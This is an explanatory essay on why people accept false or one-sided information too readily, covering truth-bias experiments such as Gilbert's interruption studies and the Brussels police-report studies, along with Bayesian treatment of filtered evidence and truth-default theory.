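# Why people accept one-sided evidence and false information too readily

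## What it means to accept, reject or discount a claim

Psychologists have reported for several decades that people give too much weight to false information, to withdrawn information, and to evidence from only one side of a dispute. Much of the research uses small laboratory tasks. In one of the best known, participants play the part of a trial judge, read a police report about a robbery, and propose a prison term. They know before starting that sentences in black type are true and sentences in red type are false. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone ran this experiment in 1993, and Marsh and Yang (2017) point out that its mix of true and false statements resembles what a judge might actually hear. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) adapted the experiment for students in Brussels, and *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) extended it to professional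 judges.

The 2020 paper includes the full reports. In one, a man called Dimitri quarrels with his wife, drives to a friend's place, stops at a night shop on the way home, pulls out a pistol and leaves with 510 euros. These details are true within the case. One version adds false sentences that make the crime worse, saying that Dimitri took cocaine at his friend's place, held the gun to the clerk's head and sexually harassed a customer. The other adds false sentences that mitigate it, saying that he told the clerk to stay calm and explained that his daughter needed an operation. Participants listened to the reports, with a man's voice and a woman's voice replacing the two colours that marked sentences as true or false. Each participant heard two robberies that people in an earlier test had rated as equally serious, one with aggravating falsehoods and one with mitigating ones. A judge who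 set the false sentences aside should, on average, treat the two robbers alike.

Understanding the sentence about the gun at the clerk's head means knowing what must have happened for it to be true. Readers need to understand it before they can see what the red type refers to. But understanding the sentence doesn't determine their attitude towards it. One person may doubt what another hopes or fears, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of attitudes towards propositions.

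Acceptance means treating a claim as true in memory, inference or action, whether or not one has examined it. Someone who accepts the sentence about the gun may recall it later as part of the case, or conclude that Dimitri is dangerous, or add a year to his term. Such a person need not be ready to defend the sentence if anyone asked. (Some philosophers use "acceptance" for an attitude related to belief but separate from it; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the relation between the two as an open question.)

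To reject a claim is to understand it and then treat it as false. A reader may also suspend judgement, treating the claim as neither true nor false. The police report shows how similar these two responses can be. If it is false that Dimitri held the gun to the clerk's head, a reader will naturally conclude that he held it somewhere else. To block that inference, the experimenters told participants that the false sentences came from reports on unrelated cases. A participant who believes this has learned nothing about where the gun was, so the right response is to suspend judgement about the event itself. Pantazi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found it hard to think of the false sentences as unrelated, because they mentioned the defendant and the victim by name.

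To discount a claim or argument is to give it less weight because of what one knows about its source, how it was selected or whether it is false. The discount can be partial or complete. In the true part of the report, neighbours testified that Dimitri and his wife often argued loudly. A judge would discount this testimony somewhat after learning that the neighbours had a grudge against Dimitri, or that the prosecutor had picked them out of twenty. The judge should give no weight to a sentence from an unrelated file.

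A person can reject a claim without fully discounting it. For example, a participant might correctly answer that the sentence about the gun was false but still propose a longer prison term because of it. The experimenters therefore measured memory and judgement separately. Participants who misremembered more false sentences as true also tended to be swayed more by false sentences in their judgements, but the correlation was only 0.33 among the students and 0.37 among the judges. Measuring one is therefore not enough to establish what happens to the other.

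A veracity label tells participants that a particular claim is true or false, through red type, a speaker's voice or a word on a screen, for example. Cognitive load is a second task that takes up attention while a person processes information. In the 1993 experiment, half of the participants had to search for a digit while they read the false sentences. Plausibility is how believable a claim seems before anyone says whether it is true. A robber threatening a clerk is more plausible than soft cheese luring an armadillo out of a thicket, an example from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990). The experiments in that paper also used sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which "twyrin" is a nonsense word, so that participants had only the label to go by. With plausible material, participants may call a half-forgotten sentence true because it sounds likely.

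Truth bias is a tendency to judge claims true more often than the evidence warrants. The term describes a pattern in people's answers, not its cause. In the Brussels experiments, participants showed this bias by misremembering false sentences as true more often than they misremembered true sentences as false.

### The three findings and the dispute over one of them

People who are distracted while learning that a claim is false tend to treat it as true later. People who hear only one side of a dispute make too little allowance for the arguments they have not heard. Even after someone retracts information by saying that it was wrong or unsupported, it keeps some of its influence on people's judgements.

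Psychologists dispute the finding about distraction. Street and Richardson (2015) object in *Descartes Versus Spinoza* that the experiments behind it provide weaker evidence when participants can answer only "true" or "false", because anyone who is unsure can't say so. Pantazi and colleagues, who do believe in a truth bias, repeated the police-report experiment in 2018 and found that false sentences influenced participants about equally with and without a second task. If that is right, people are worse at setting falsehoods aside than the original experiments suggested, and distraction makes little difference.

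The dispute matters beyond the laboratory because Gilbert and colleagues ended their 1990 paper by describing human beings as more gullible than suspicious. Mercier (2017) cites that paper as an example of the widespread academic claim that people are gullible. The findings on missing arguments and on retractions are less disputed, though both effects depend on conditions.

### Two accounts of how people come to believe

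Gilbert and colleagues explained the effect of distraction with an idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, which they contrasted with the view of René Descartes. On the Cartesian account, a person first understands a claim and then assesses it, and can accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. On the Spinozan account, understanding a claim includes accepting it. Rejection is a later step that takes effort, and a tired or busy person may never get to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes more recent versions of the Spinozan theory, in which acceptance is automatic and can happen even when a person is not attending to the claim, while rejection requires attention and working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

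Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library of a few million books, only a small number of them fiction. The librarian wants to tell fiction from nonfiction by looking at the spines. The librarian could paste a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction, so that a bare spine means only that nobody has assessed the book. Tagging only the fiction would save a great deal of work, but a new novel without a tag would look exactly like nonfiction. The Cartesian mind uses two tags, one for true claims and one for false. The Spinozan mind tags only the claims it has found to be false, so a claim it has merely understood looks the same as one it has checked and confirmed.

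A visitor who asks about a famous book cannot find out which system the library uses, because either librarian will correctly say that *Civilization and Its Discontents* is nonfiction. The two procedures give identical results whenever they run to the end, so the answers of people who have had time to think do not show which procedure they used. But suppose the visitor puts *War of the Worlds* on a shelf and keeps the librarian from reading it. Asked about the new book, the librarian who tags fiction and nonfiction in different colours will say that it has not been assessed. The librarian who tags only fiction will see no tag and wrongly say that it is nonfiction.

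An experimenter can run the same test on a person by interrupting them just after a label marks a claim as true or false. If the Spinozan account is correct, the interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones but not affect how they judge true claims, because only rejecting a claim takes a further step. The Cartesian account gives no reason to expect this asymmetry, since accepting and rejecting result from the same assessment. The test needs true claims as well as false ones because, if interruption also made people better at identifying true claims, they might simply be answering "true" to everything.

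Gilbert and colleagues point out in a note that Spinoza's thesis requires only that people momentarily believe what they understand, whether or not they go on believing it. A calm reader who correctly calls the red sentence false is therefore not evidence against the thesis. An error on a memory test some minutes later supports the thesis only indirectly, because one has to assume that the person never finished the interrupted step and is not guessing to fill a gap in memory.

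Tagging only fiction makes sense in a library of mostly nonfiction, but a library full of novels would do better to tag the nonfiction. People might likewise accept claims by default for convenience and switch to doubting them when they expect lies, for example at a propagandist's speech. Gilbert and colleagues tested this possibility. The strongest form of the Spinozan account rules it out, because on that account understanding a claim includes accepting it, so no warning can prevent acceptance.

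### What "too readily" means

To say that people believe something too readily is to say that they go beyond some proper level, and researchers have fixed that level in different ways. The simplest is to compare answers with known facts. The experimenter decides which sentences are false and counts the mistakes. This is clear-cut, but it can make a sensible habit look like a fault. Pantazi and colleagues note that most of what people hear in ordinary life is presumably true, so that accepting claims by default may serve them well. Each of their reports contained 27 true statements and 7 false ones. A participant who had forgotten every label and guessed "true" each time would have been right about four times in five over the whole report. The memory test, however, contained as many false statements from the report as true ones, and there the same habit is right only half the time. (The habit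 cannot be a simple response to the mix in the reports, since the truth bias also appeared in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements.)

Studies of one-sided evidence often have no known fact to compare judgements with. For example, nobody can look up the correct verdict in an invented lawsuit. Researchers instead have some participants hear one side and others hear both, and use the judgements of the fully informed group as the standard. The difference between the groups shows how far the missing arguments would have moved those who heard one side. This assumes that people who hear both sides judge reasonably well. In a single dispute, people who heard one side may differ from the standard and still have judged reasonably, because the missing arguments may have been stronger than anyone could have expected. That explanation is less plausible if the difference appears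 in many disputes and always favours the side people heard.

Probability theory gives a standard for how much evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It treats confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the change depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sentence about the gun is an easy case. If it comes from an unrelated file, it was just as likely to appear in the report whether Dimitri was violent or gentle, so it should not change the judge's confidence. Most cases are harder, because the right change depends on what the judge may reasonably assume about the person who supplied the evidence. An experimenter who controls how the evidence arises, as in a game with known odds, can calculate the right change. For a newspaper report or a lawyer's speech, the calculation needs assumptions that people can dispute.

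### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are better known and can also lead people to believe false things, but they work differently. Confirmation bias is relying selectively on information that supports what one already believes, and motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. Most of the experiments on acceptance and discounting use material that participants have no prior beliefs about and no stake in. Participants in the police-report experiment, for example, have never heard of Dimitri and gain nothing from a long or short sentence, and nobody has a stake in whether a twyrin is a doctor.

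Courtrooms show why the difference matters. Suppose jurors learn that a defendant admitted his guilt to his own lawyer, and the judge tells them to ignore it because the law protects such conversations. If they convict him anyway, they may have been unable to ignore the admission, or unwilling to because it is probably true and they want a just verdict. Pantazi and colleagues used false statements partly to remove this second explanation. A juror who wants justice has no reason to punish a man for something the experimenter has said is false.

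Some theorists trace confirmation bias and truth bias to a common source. Pantazi and colleagues count both as instances of "meta-cognitive myopia", the psychologist Klaus Fiedler's term for a general tendency to respond to information while neglecting where it came from and how good it is. Gilbert and colleagues suggested more specifically that when people test a hypothesis, their tendency to look for confirming evidence may arise because they have already begun to accept the hypothesis merely by considering it. If so, some of what looks like defending an old opinion may begin before the person has formed an opinion. Researchers can look for that early stage by using neutral material, whereas many participants have already chosen a side on political claims.

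## How far a rational judge should move on an unverified claim or a one-sided case

If the sentences in Dimitri's police report had carried no labels, a judge who read that Dimitri took cocaine at his friend's place would have only the report writer's word for it. How much more confident the judge should become depends on three probabilities: the prior, p, which is the probability the judge gave the claim before reading it; h, the chance that the source would make the claim if it is true; and f, the chance that the source would make it if it is false.

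Say that p is 0.30, h is 0.8 and f is 0.2, and imagine 1,000 such cases. The robber took cocaine in 300 of them, and the source reports it in 240. In the other 700 he took none, but the source reports it anyway in 140. A judge who has read the claim is dealing with one of these 380 cases. The claim is true in 240 of them, so the judge's confidence should rise to 240/380, or about 0.63. In general,

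posterior = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where the posterior is the probability the judge should give the claim after reading it. This is Bayes' theorem, with the source's statement as the evidence.

The source affects the judge's answer only through the ratio of h to f, which is 4 here. This is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7, multiplies by 4 and ends at 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63 again. A source that mentioned cocaine in only 8% of cases where the claim was true and 2% of cases where it was false would deserve the same weight.

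If h and f are equal, they cancel out and the judge stays at 0.30. A judge should respond this way to an advocate's bare claim if the advocate would have made it whether or not it was true. *The Bottom Line*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, describes two box owners bidding to hire a clever arguer, who will argue that the winner's box contains a diamond. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more.

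Discounting a claim because of its source therefore means moving the likelihood ratio towards 1, or to exactly 1 if the discount is complete. Philosophers distinguish this from having evidence that the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who says his name is Fritz. If we learn that he is a pathological liar, his statement is no longer evidence of his name, but that gives us no reason to think he is called something else. Reliable testimony that his name is Leopold would give us such a reason.

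### Ten facts and a lawyer

Lawyers usually support their claims with facts, but even true facts can mislead when someone with an interest in the outcome has chosen them. Suppose that ten facts bear on a dispute. Each favours the plaintiff with probability 0.6 if she is in the right and 0.4 if she is in the wrong, independently of the others. The judge initially thinks the probability that she is in the right is 0.5. Her lawyer, who never lies, presents four of the facts, all in her favour.

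If a clerk had drawn those four facts at random, each would be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable when the plaintiff is right as when the plaintiff is wrong. The four together would be 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 times as probable. A judge who started at even odds should then move to odds of 5.06 to 1, which is a probability of 5.06/6.06, or about 0.84, that the plaintiff is right.

If the judge knows that the lawyer shows every fact that helps his client, the judge can infer that the six facts kept back favour the defendant. Each of them is two-thirds as probable if the plaintiff is right as if she is wrong, so together they have a likelihood ratio of (2/3)^6, or 0.088. All ten facts have a likelihood ratio of 5.06 × 0.088 = 0.44, which gives a probability of 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31, that the plaintiff is right. After hearing four true facts in her favour, the judge should therefore think her less likely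 to be right than the one-half he started from. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on the website of the writer Gwern, reaches a similar result with a statistical model of censored data. On that model, people who become more convinced of their opinion after hearing a weak case against it may be reasoning correctly.

Suppose instead that the court allows the lawyer only four facts. He will show four favourable facts whether the file contains four or ten, so the judge learns only that there are at least four. If the plaintiff is right, the chance of exactly k favourable facts is the number of ways to pick k facts out of ten, times 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k). For zero, one, two and three facts this gives 0.0001, 0.0016, 0.0106 and 0.0425, so the chance of at least four is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945. If she is wrong, 0.6 and 0.4 swap places, the four chances become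 0.006, 0.040, 0.121 and 0.215, and the chance of at least four is 0.618. The likelihood ratio is 0.945/0.618 = 1.53, so the judge should move to about 0.60.

So the same four facts, in the same words, warrant 0.84, 0.31 or 0.60 depending on how they were selected, and the judge cannot tell which from the facts alone. A jury that hears only one side's case has a similar problem, and should usually move less than the arguments would justify at face value.

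Selection neglect means treating filtered evidence as if it were a fair sample. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer can show at most four facts, and the plaintiff is right in half of 2,000 disputes. The lawyer will show four favourable facts in 945 of the disputes where the plaintiff is right and in 618 where the plaintiff is wrong. A judge who neglects selection will be 84% confident that the plaintiff is right in each of these 1,563 disputes, but the plaintiff will be right in only 60% of them.

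A judge can accept one-sided evidence too readily without being careless or bad at arithmetic. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a receiver who averages what competing advocates choose to display, and proves that Bayes' theorem requires this of someone who believes that the selection has nothing to do with the truth or with the evidence. That belief is false, but the receiver reasons correctly from it. Telling people to weigh the evidence more carefully may therefore not help, since they may already be doing so.

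Real judges often don't know which rule the lawyer follows. If the judge thinks the lawyer is equally likely to be showing every favourable fact or to be limited to four, the answer is about 0.55. This is higher than the midpoint between 0.31 and 0.60 because a lawyer with a limit of four presents exactly four facts much more often than a lawyer without one, so seeing four facts makes a limit more likely.

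Judges also don't usually know how many facts there are. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender can run extra experiments and reveal only some of the results, and the receiver doesn't see the hidden results or know how many experiments were run. The total number of facts greatly affects what the judge should believe. If the lawyer shows every favourable fact and there are six facts in all, the judge's belief should be 0.69. With eight facts, the favourable and unfavourable ones balance, so it should stay at 0.50. With twelve, it should fall to 0.16.

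### Hearing a fact and knowing how it was chosen

Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker is reporting every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Selection can also make evidence stronger than it looks. If a listener knows that the speaker would mention these flips only if all ten together made it more than 98% probable that the coin favours heads, the listener should become at least that confident.

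Yudkowsky thinks the listener should ask what the world is like if a speaker following a particular procedure said the fourth flip came up heads, rather than what it is like if the flip did come up heads. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) makes this idea precise, and one of its examples is an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. Since either a or c must then survive, a's chance of survival seems to have risen from one-third to one-half. But a could have reasoned the same way if the jailer had named c, and it would be odd if asking the question improved his chances whatever the answer.

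The updating rule resolves the puzzle. The prior probability that a survives is one-third. If a is going to die, b and c are equally likely to survive, and the jailer names b only when c is the survivor, so f is one-half. If a is going to survive, the jailer can name either b or c, and h is the chance that he names b. If the jailer picks at random, h is also one-half, and a's chance of survival stays at one-third. If he always names b when he can, h is 1, and a's chance rises to one-half. If he avoids naming b whenever possible, h is 0, and a knows on hearing b named that he will die.

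A listener can safely ignore how the speaker chose what to reveal if the listener was equally likely to hear the statement in every situation it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. In the prisoners' case, it holds for the answer "b" only if the jailer always names b when he has a choice. But then it fails for the answer "c", which he gives only when b will survive. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes other rules for cases like this, where ignoring the selection gives the wrong answer but modelling it properly is also difficult.

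Philosophers have a more general principle, the requirement of total evidence, which says that people should base their confidence in a claim on all the relevant evidence they have. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, traces it to Rudolf Carnap's work of 1950, among others. That evidence often includes how the rest of it was collected, as Kotzen (2012) points out in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*. He uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone who nets a large fish from a pond has some evidence that most fish in the pond are large. But if the holes in the net turn out to be too big to hold a small fish, the catch is no evidence of this, because the net would have brought up a large fish whether or not most of the fish were large.

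The judge has to decide how much to take as given. If that includes the fact that this lawyer presented these four facts, then the judge was certain to hear them whichever side is right, and by the same reasoning no evidence would ever support anything. Kotzen calls this the line-drawing problem. The ten-facts calculation avoids it by taking as given only the lawyer's rule for choosing facts, and treating what he presented under that rule as the evidence.

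Some philosophers would go further and give up the requirement of total evidence. *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence* (Epstein, 2016) argues that people assessing the outcome of a chance process should use only evidence they could have described before seeing the outcome. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) replies that Epstein's counterexamples fail on at least one natural reading of the requirement. The disagreement probably makes no difference to the judge, who could have described the lawyer's rule, and every number of facts the lawyer might present, before the lawyer spoke.

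None of this justifies dismissing an argument merely because an advocate made it. The lawyer with a limit of four still moved the judge from 0.50 to 0.60. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse for ignoring whatever one dislikes. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the dispute already, including the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suppose their side has more points they haven't heard. Someone new to a dispute who has heard only one side most needs to allow for what is missing.

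A second advocate can supply much of what the first leaves out. If the defendant's lawyer may also show four facts and does so, the judge knows that between four and six of the ten facts favour the plaintiff. That is equally probable whether the plaintiff is right or wrong, so the judge returns to a 0.50 probability that she is right. Yudkowsky thinks that two biased arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has just two sides, but he doubts that this works when it has many.

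### The case for trusting by default

This calculation takes effort, and most people do nothing like it when a neighbour tells them the shop is closed. There is a respectable argument that they are right not to. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's proof that using more evidence never makes a person worse off on average, provided that doing so takes almost no effort or money.

Schurz explains the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Carrying it is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average, so the walker should leave it at home. But a falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95%, and carrying the umbrella is then worth 2.8 on average. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance of rain is 15% and the walker should still leave the umbrella at home.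 Looking at the barometer can only help, because the walker changes plans only when the change is an improvement. On these numbers, the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so looking is worth 2.8/16, or about 0.18 units a day. If looking is more trouble than that, the walker should leave without doing it.

The same logic applies to checking what people say. Suppose 5% of the statements someone hears are false, believing a false one wastes ten minutes on average, and checking a statement takes one minute. Believing everything then wastes an average of half a minute per statement, less than the time needed to check, so accepting first is the better policy. If 20% are false, believing everything wastes two minutes per statement, and checking is better. Checking is also better when mistakes do serious harm, as they do in a criminal trial.

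The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built a theory of deception on this idea. In truth-default theory, which Levine (2014) first set out at article length in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, people presume that others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, and usually don't even consider that a statement might be false. The presumption makes communication efficient, and it is mostly correct because most people are honest most of the time. But it also makes people easy to deceive now and then. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, an overview on his website, Levine recounts that he once took truth bias for lazy or faulty thinking and came to see it as useful. He counts Gilbert's Spinozan model among the sources of the theory, but trusting by default could be sensible even if that model is wrong.

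Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, support the premise that people are generally honest, and add that most dishonesty is fairly benign or well meant, such as lying to spare someone's feelings. They also report that people tend to be more honest when honesty benefits them or makes them look good. A high rate of honesty in everyday conversation therefore may not hold in settings where people gain from lying.

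People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. If they were good at it, they could judge each statement on its merits, and trusting by default would be harder to defend. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which a total of 24,483 people tried to spot lies without special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short messages, each from a different stranger. Across the reports, people were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only about 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards calling messages true.

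People call true messages true 61% of the time and call false messages true about 52% of the time. The impression that a speaker is honest therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.17. A judge who gave a claim a probability of 0.30 and then formed that impression should raise that probability to about 0.33.

Like the memory test in the Brussels experiments, these studies can make truth bias look worse than it is, because nearly nine in ten of the groups in the meta-analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths. If nine statements in ten were true and people went on classifying truths and lies at the same rates, they would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who simply believed everything would be right 90% of the time. On those rates, believing everything beats the average person's judgement as soon as more than about 55% of statements are true. (This counts every mistake equally,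 and assumes that people would not become more trusting as lies became rarer, which they might.)

The main objection to trust as a general policy is that, by the same arithmetic, disbelieving everything does better once fewer than about 46% of statements are true. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues that truth bias is useful only where most people tell the truth and the clues to lying are weak. He says a bias towards disbelief serves people better where lying is common, and that they should use the clues when those are strong. He cites an experiment in which participants knew the motive behind each statement and detected lies almost perfectly.

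Street proposes instead that people adapt, using information about the particular statement when it is good and otherwise relying on what they know of the setting, such as how often salespeople have lied to them. This is close to the updating rule, where knowledge of the setting serves as the prior and information about the statement determines the likelihood ratio. Street points to police officers, who expect suspects to lie and tend to judge them as lying. Levine reports that he has never found such a bias towards disbelief in his own data, and that participants in his first experiment leaned towards belief even after he and his co-author had made them highly suspicious.

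Street also complains that truth-default theory is hard to test, because almost anything that leads someone to suspect a lie can count as one of its triggers. Levine and Street compare their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and agree that the two propose very different mental processes but predict much of the same behaviour. So a finding that people believe most of what they hear doesn't favour either theory, and it doesn't show that people are irrational.

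The argument for default trust also has a limit, because it concerns only whether a statement is honest. Every fact the plaintiff's lawyer presented was true. A judge could check all four and still arrive at 0.84 when the right answer was 0.60 or 0.31. Honest speakers can cause this mistake too, because they can leave things out without lying.

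## Experiments that interrupt people as they learn a claim is false

On the Spinozan account, interrupting people just as they learn that a claim is false should lead them to remember it as true, but interruption should not similarly lead them to remember true claims as false. Gilbert and colleagues tested this prediction in three studies at the University of Texas.

### Invented words

In the first study, the researchers told 35 female students that the experiment was about how people learn a language abroad, where a visitor often guesses what a word means and finds out only later whether the guess was right. A computer showed each student 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor," for eight seconds each. The students were told that the nonsense words were Hopi. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds, or the screen stayed blank. On some trials, a tone sounded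 three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. The students thought this measured their reaction speed, but it was meant to interrupt them.

Only 12 of the sentences counted toward the results. Six were labeled "true" and six "false", and the tone interrupted two in each group. At the end, the students answered questions based on these 12 sentences ("Is a twyrin a doctor?"), mixed with nine questions about sentences they had never seen. They could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen". The table's last column combines "no information" and "never seen".

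| Label | Tone | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False | No | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False | Yes | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Without the tone, the students did equally well on true and false sentences. With it, their accuracy on false sentences fell from 55% to 35%, while their accuracy on true ones stayed about the same, at 58%. As the Spinozan account predicts, students who heard the tone mistook false sentences for true ones more often (33% of the time) than true sentences for false ones (17%).

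The crucial test is whether the tone affected false sentences differently from true ones. For correct answers, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100, slightly below the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. For reversals, where a student took a true sentence for false or a false one for true, the figure was 6 in 100, slightly above the cutoff.

The percentages also come from very few answers. Gilbert and colleagues dropped two students who had missed a tone. The remaining 33 each answered two questions about interrupted false sentences, which gives 66 answers in total. The fall from 55% to 35% is therefore a difference of about 13 answers, and the rise in false sentences taken for true, from 21% to 33%, is a difference of about eight.

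Even at face value, the effect is weaker than a strict Spinozan might hope. If the tone had always stopped students from tagging a false sentence as false, they would have remembered it just like a true one and called it true about 58% of the time. They actually called false sentences true 33% of the time and false slightly more often. Presumably many had already taken in the label when the tone sounded.

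### Were the students guessing?

Perhaps the tone only made students forget some of what they had learned, and they guessed "true" when they didn't know. Gilbert and colleagues considered two versions of this objection.

The results count against the first version, in which students forgot the interrupted sentences altogether. Students mistook only 9% of the interrupted sentences for new ones, against 8% of the others. And when they wrongly claimed to recognise a new sentence, they called it false more often than true (8% of the new sentences against 3%), so they leaned towards "false" when they had nothing in memory to go on.

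In the second version, students remembered the sentence but were unsure whether it was true. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that unsure people hesitate, so they looked at how long students took to answer. They found no sign of extra hesitation over interrupted sentences. Students answered questions about these in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the others. When they mistook a false sentence for a true one, they took 3.4 seconds if the tone had interrupted it and 4.0 if it hadn't.

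The reply about forgotten sentences is sound for sentences students have forgotten entirely, but students who recognise a sentence and have forgotten only its label may well guess differently. In the Brussels experiments of 2018, Pantazi and colleagues also found that people called new sentences false more often than true. They suggest that a sentence people have met before feels familiar and is easy to take in, and that people treat this feeling as a sign of truth, so new sentences seem false by comparison. If that is right, students would guess "false" for unseen sentences and "true" for ones whose labels they have forgotten. This could produce the 1990 results without anyone believing a sentence at the moment of understanding it.

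The four buttons didn't quite solve the problem either. "No information" meant that the computer had shown the sentence without a label, so a student who knew that a label had appeared, but not which one, had no button for that and had to pick something. Quick response times may reflect confidence, but people can also guess quickly.

Another weakness is that the claims used nonsense words, so participants couldn't evaluate them. Most false claims in ordinary life conflict with something the listener already knows, so the listener may be able to reject them without being told they are false. The cover story could also matter, since someone learning a language has good reason to memorise correct translations and little reason to memorise wrong ones.

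Nadarevic and Erdfelder later ran an experiment with both nonsense and ordinary trivia, distracting people while they took in the labels. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reports that distraction hurt memory for both true and false labels with trivia, but only for true labels with nonsense. The nonsense result is the reverse of the 1990 result.

### Smiling faces and a warning in advance

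If people who expect a falsehood can start by doubting what they hear or see, interrupting them should make them mistake true claims for false ones. The strict Spinozan account rules this out. Gilbert and colleagues tested the prediction in their second study, using faces instead of sentences.

They showed 20 students, again all women, video clips of 16 smiling men. They told the students that half of the men had been put in a happy mood and half in a sad one before being asked to smile, so some smiles expressed true happiness and others false. The word "true" or "false" appeared just before or just after each face. On four trials, a high or low tone sounded after the student had seen both the face and the label, and she had to press the matching button. Later she saw eight of the faces again and had to say whether each man's happiness had been true or false, with no other options.

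Gilbert and colleagues analysed the answers of 18 students. The interruption reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%, while correct answers about true smiles went from 60% to 65%. Whether the label came before or after the face made no detectable difference, so knowing in advance that a smile was false did not seem to protect students from the effect.

This finding matters a great deal to the strict account because it is the evidence that suggests acceptance is compulsory and not just a habit. But it rests on very few answers. Each student saw only one interrupted false face with the label first and one with the label second, so the comparison depends on 18 answers of each kind. The experiment could therefore have missed a considerable benefit from the warning. The warning also applied to one face at a time, in a series that mixed true and false smiles, which is quite different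 from listening to a propagandist and expecting lies throughout.

After an interruption, students called 65% of both the true and the false faces true, so their answers no longer distinguished true smiles from false ones. This is what we would expect if they had accepted every face as sincere and never got as far as rejecting any. We would expect the same result if they had forgotten both kinds of label and leaned towards "true" when guessing, in which case their score on true smiles stayed steady through luck rather than memory. Gilbert and colleagues considered that the smiles might have looked sincere, and had two people rate them. The average was 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the faces were not especially convincing. But people can lean towards "true" for other reasons, so later researchers built guessing into their models.

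### Reading without judging

The third study did not use the tone. If understanding a sentence includes accepting it, just reading a false sentence should make it more believable a moment later, even to someone who knows it is false.

Thirty students, mostly men this time, learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, for example that it has white fur. They saw each fact three times. They then saw a long series of test sentences, and before each one the screen told them either to judge whether it was true or to read it as fast as possible. A fake eye-tracker stood in front of them so that they wouldn't skip the reading. The true and false sentences each came up twice, about ten seconds apart. A student might speed-read "Glarks have brown fur" and then have to judge it three trials later.

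Students correctly judged 83.1% of false sentences they had not just read, and 75.5% of those they had. For true sentences, reading first raised the score from 91.6% to 95.9%. So reading a sentence first made students more likely to call it true, whether or not it was. The difference between true and false sentences was again just significant at the 5% level.

The students seem to have read the sentences without judging whether they were true. They took about 1.3 seconds to read a sentence and 1.9 seconds to judge one, and they were slower with false sentences only when judging.

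This study addresses one complaint about the first, because students who had learned about glarks could evaluate the claims for themselves. But the effect was limited. Students still rejected a false sentence three times out of four after reading it, and the drop of 7.6 percentage points is about 11 of some 145 answers.

Familiarity is again a rival explanation, since psychologists have long known that repeating a statement makes it seem truer. Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had judged a false sentence the first time did better the second time than students who had only read it, although both groups had seen it equally often. But students who pressed "no" ten seconds ago can remember doing so, which could easily outweigh any feeling of familiarity, while students who only read the sentence have no earlier answer to remember. The comparison therefore shows that judging helps,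 but not whether reading a false sentence causes errors through acceptance or through familiarity.

### From memory to prison terms

Being wrong about a twyrin has few consequences, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone ran three further experiments to find out whether people would act on claims they had been too busy to reject. They reported the results in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993).

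The first is the original version of the police-report experiment, which used red and black sentences. Participants read the reports aloud as the text scrolled across a screen. During the false sentences, half the participants also had to press a button whenever a 5 appeared in a row of digits scrolling below the text.

Read the Sequences, an online edition of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the average prison terms that participants recommended. Those who weren't searching for digits recommended 7.03 years when the false sentences made the crime worse and 6.03 when they excused it. Those who were searching recommended 5.83 years when the sentences excused the crime and nearly twice as much when they made it worse. The search also led people to misremember more false sentences as true, but had no such effect on their memory for true ones.

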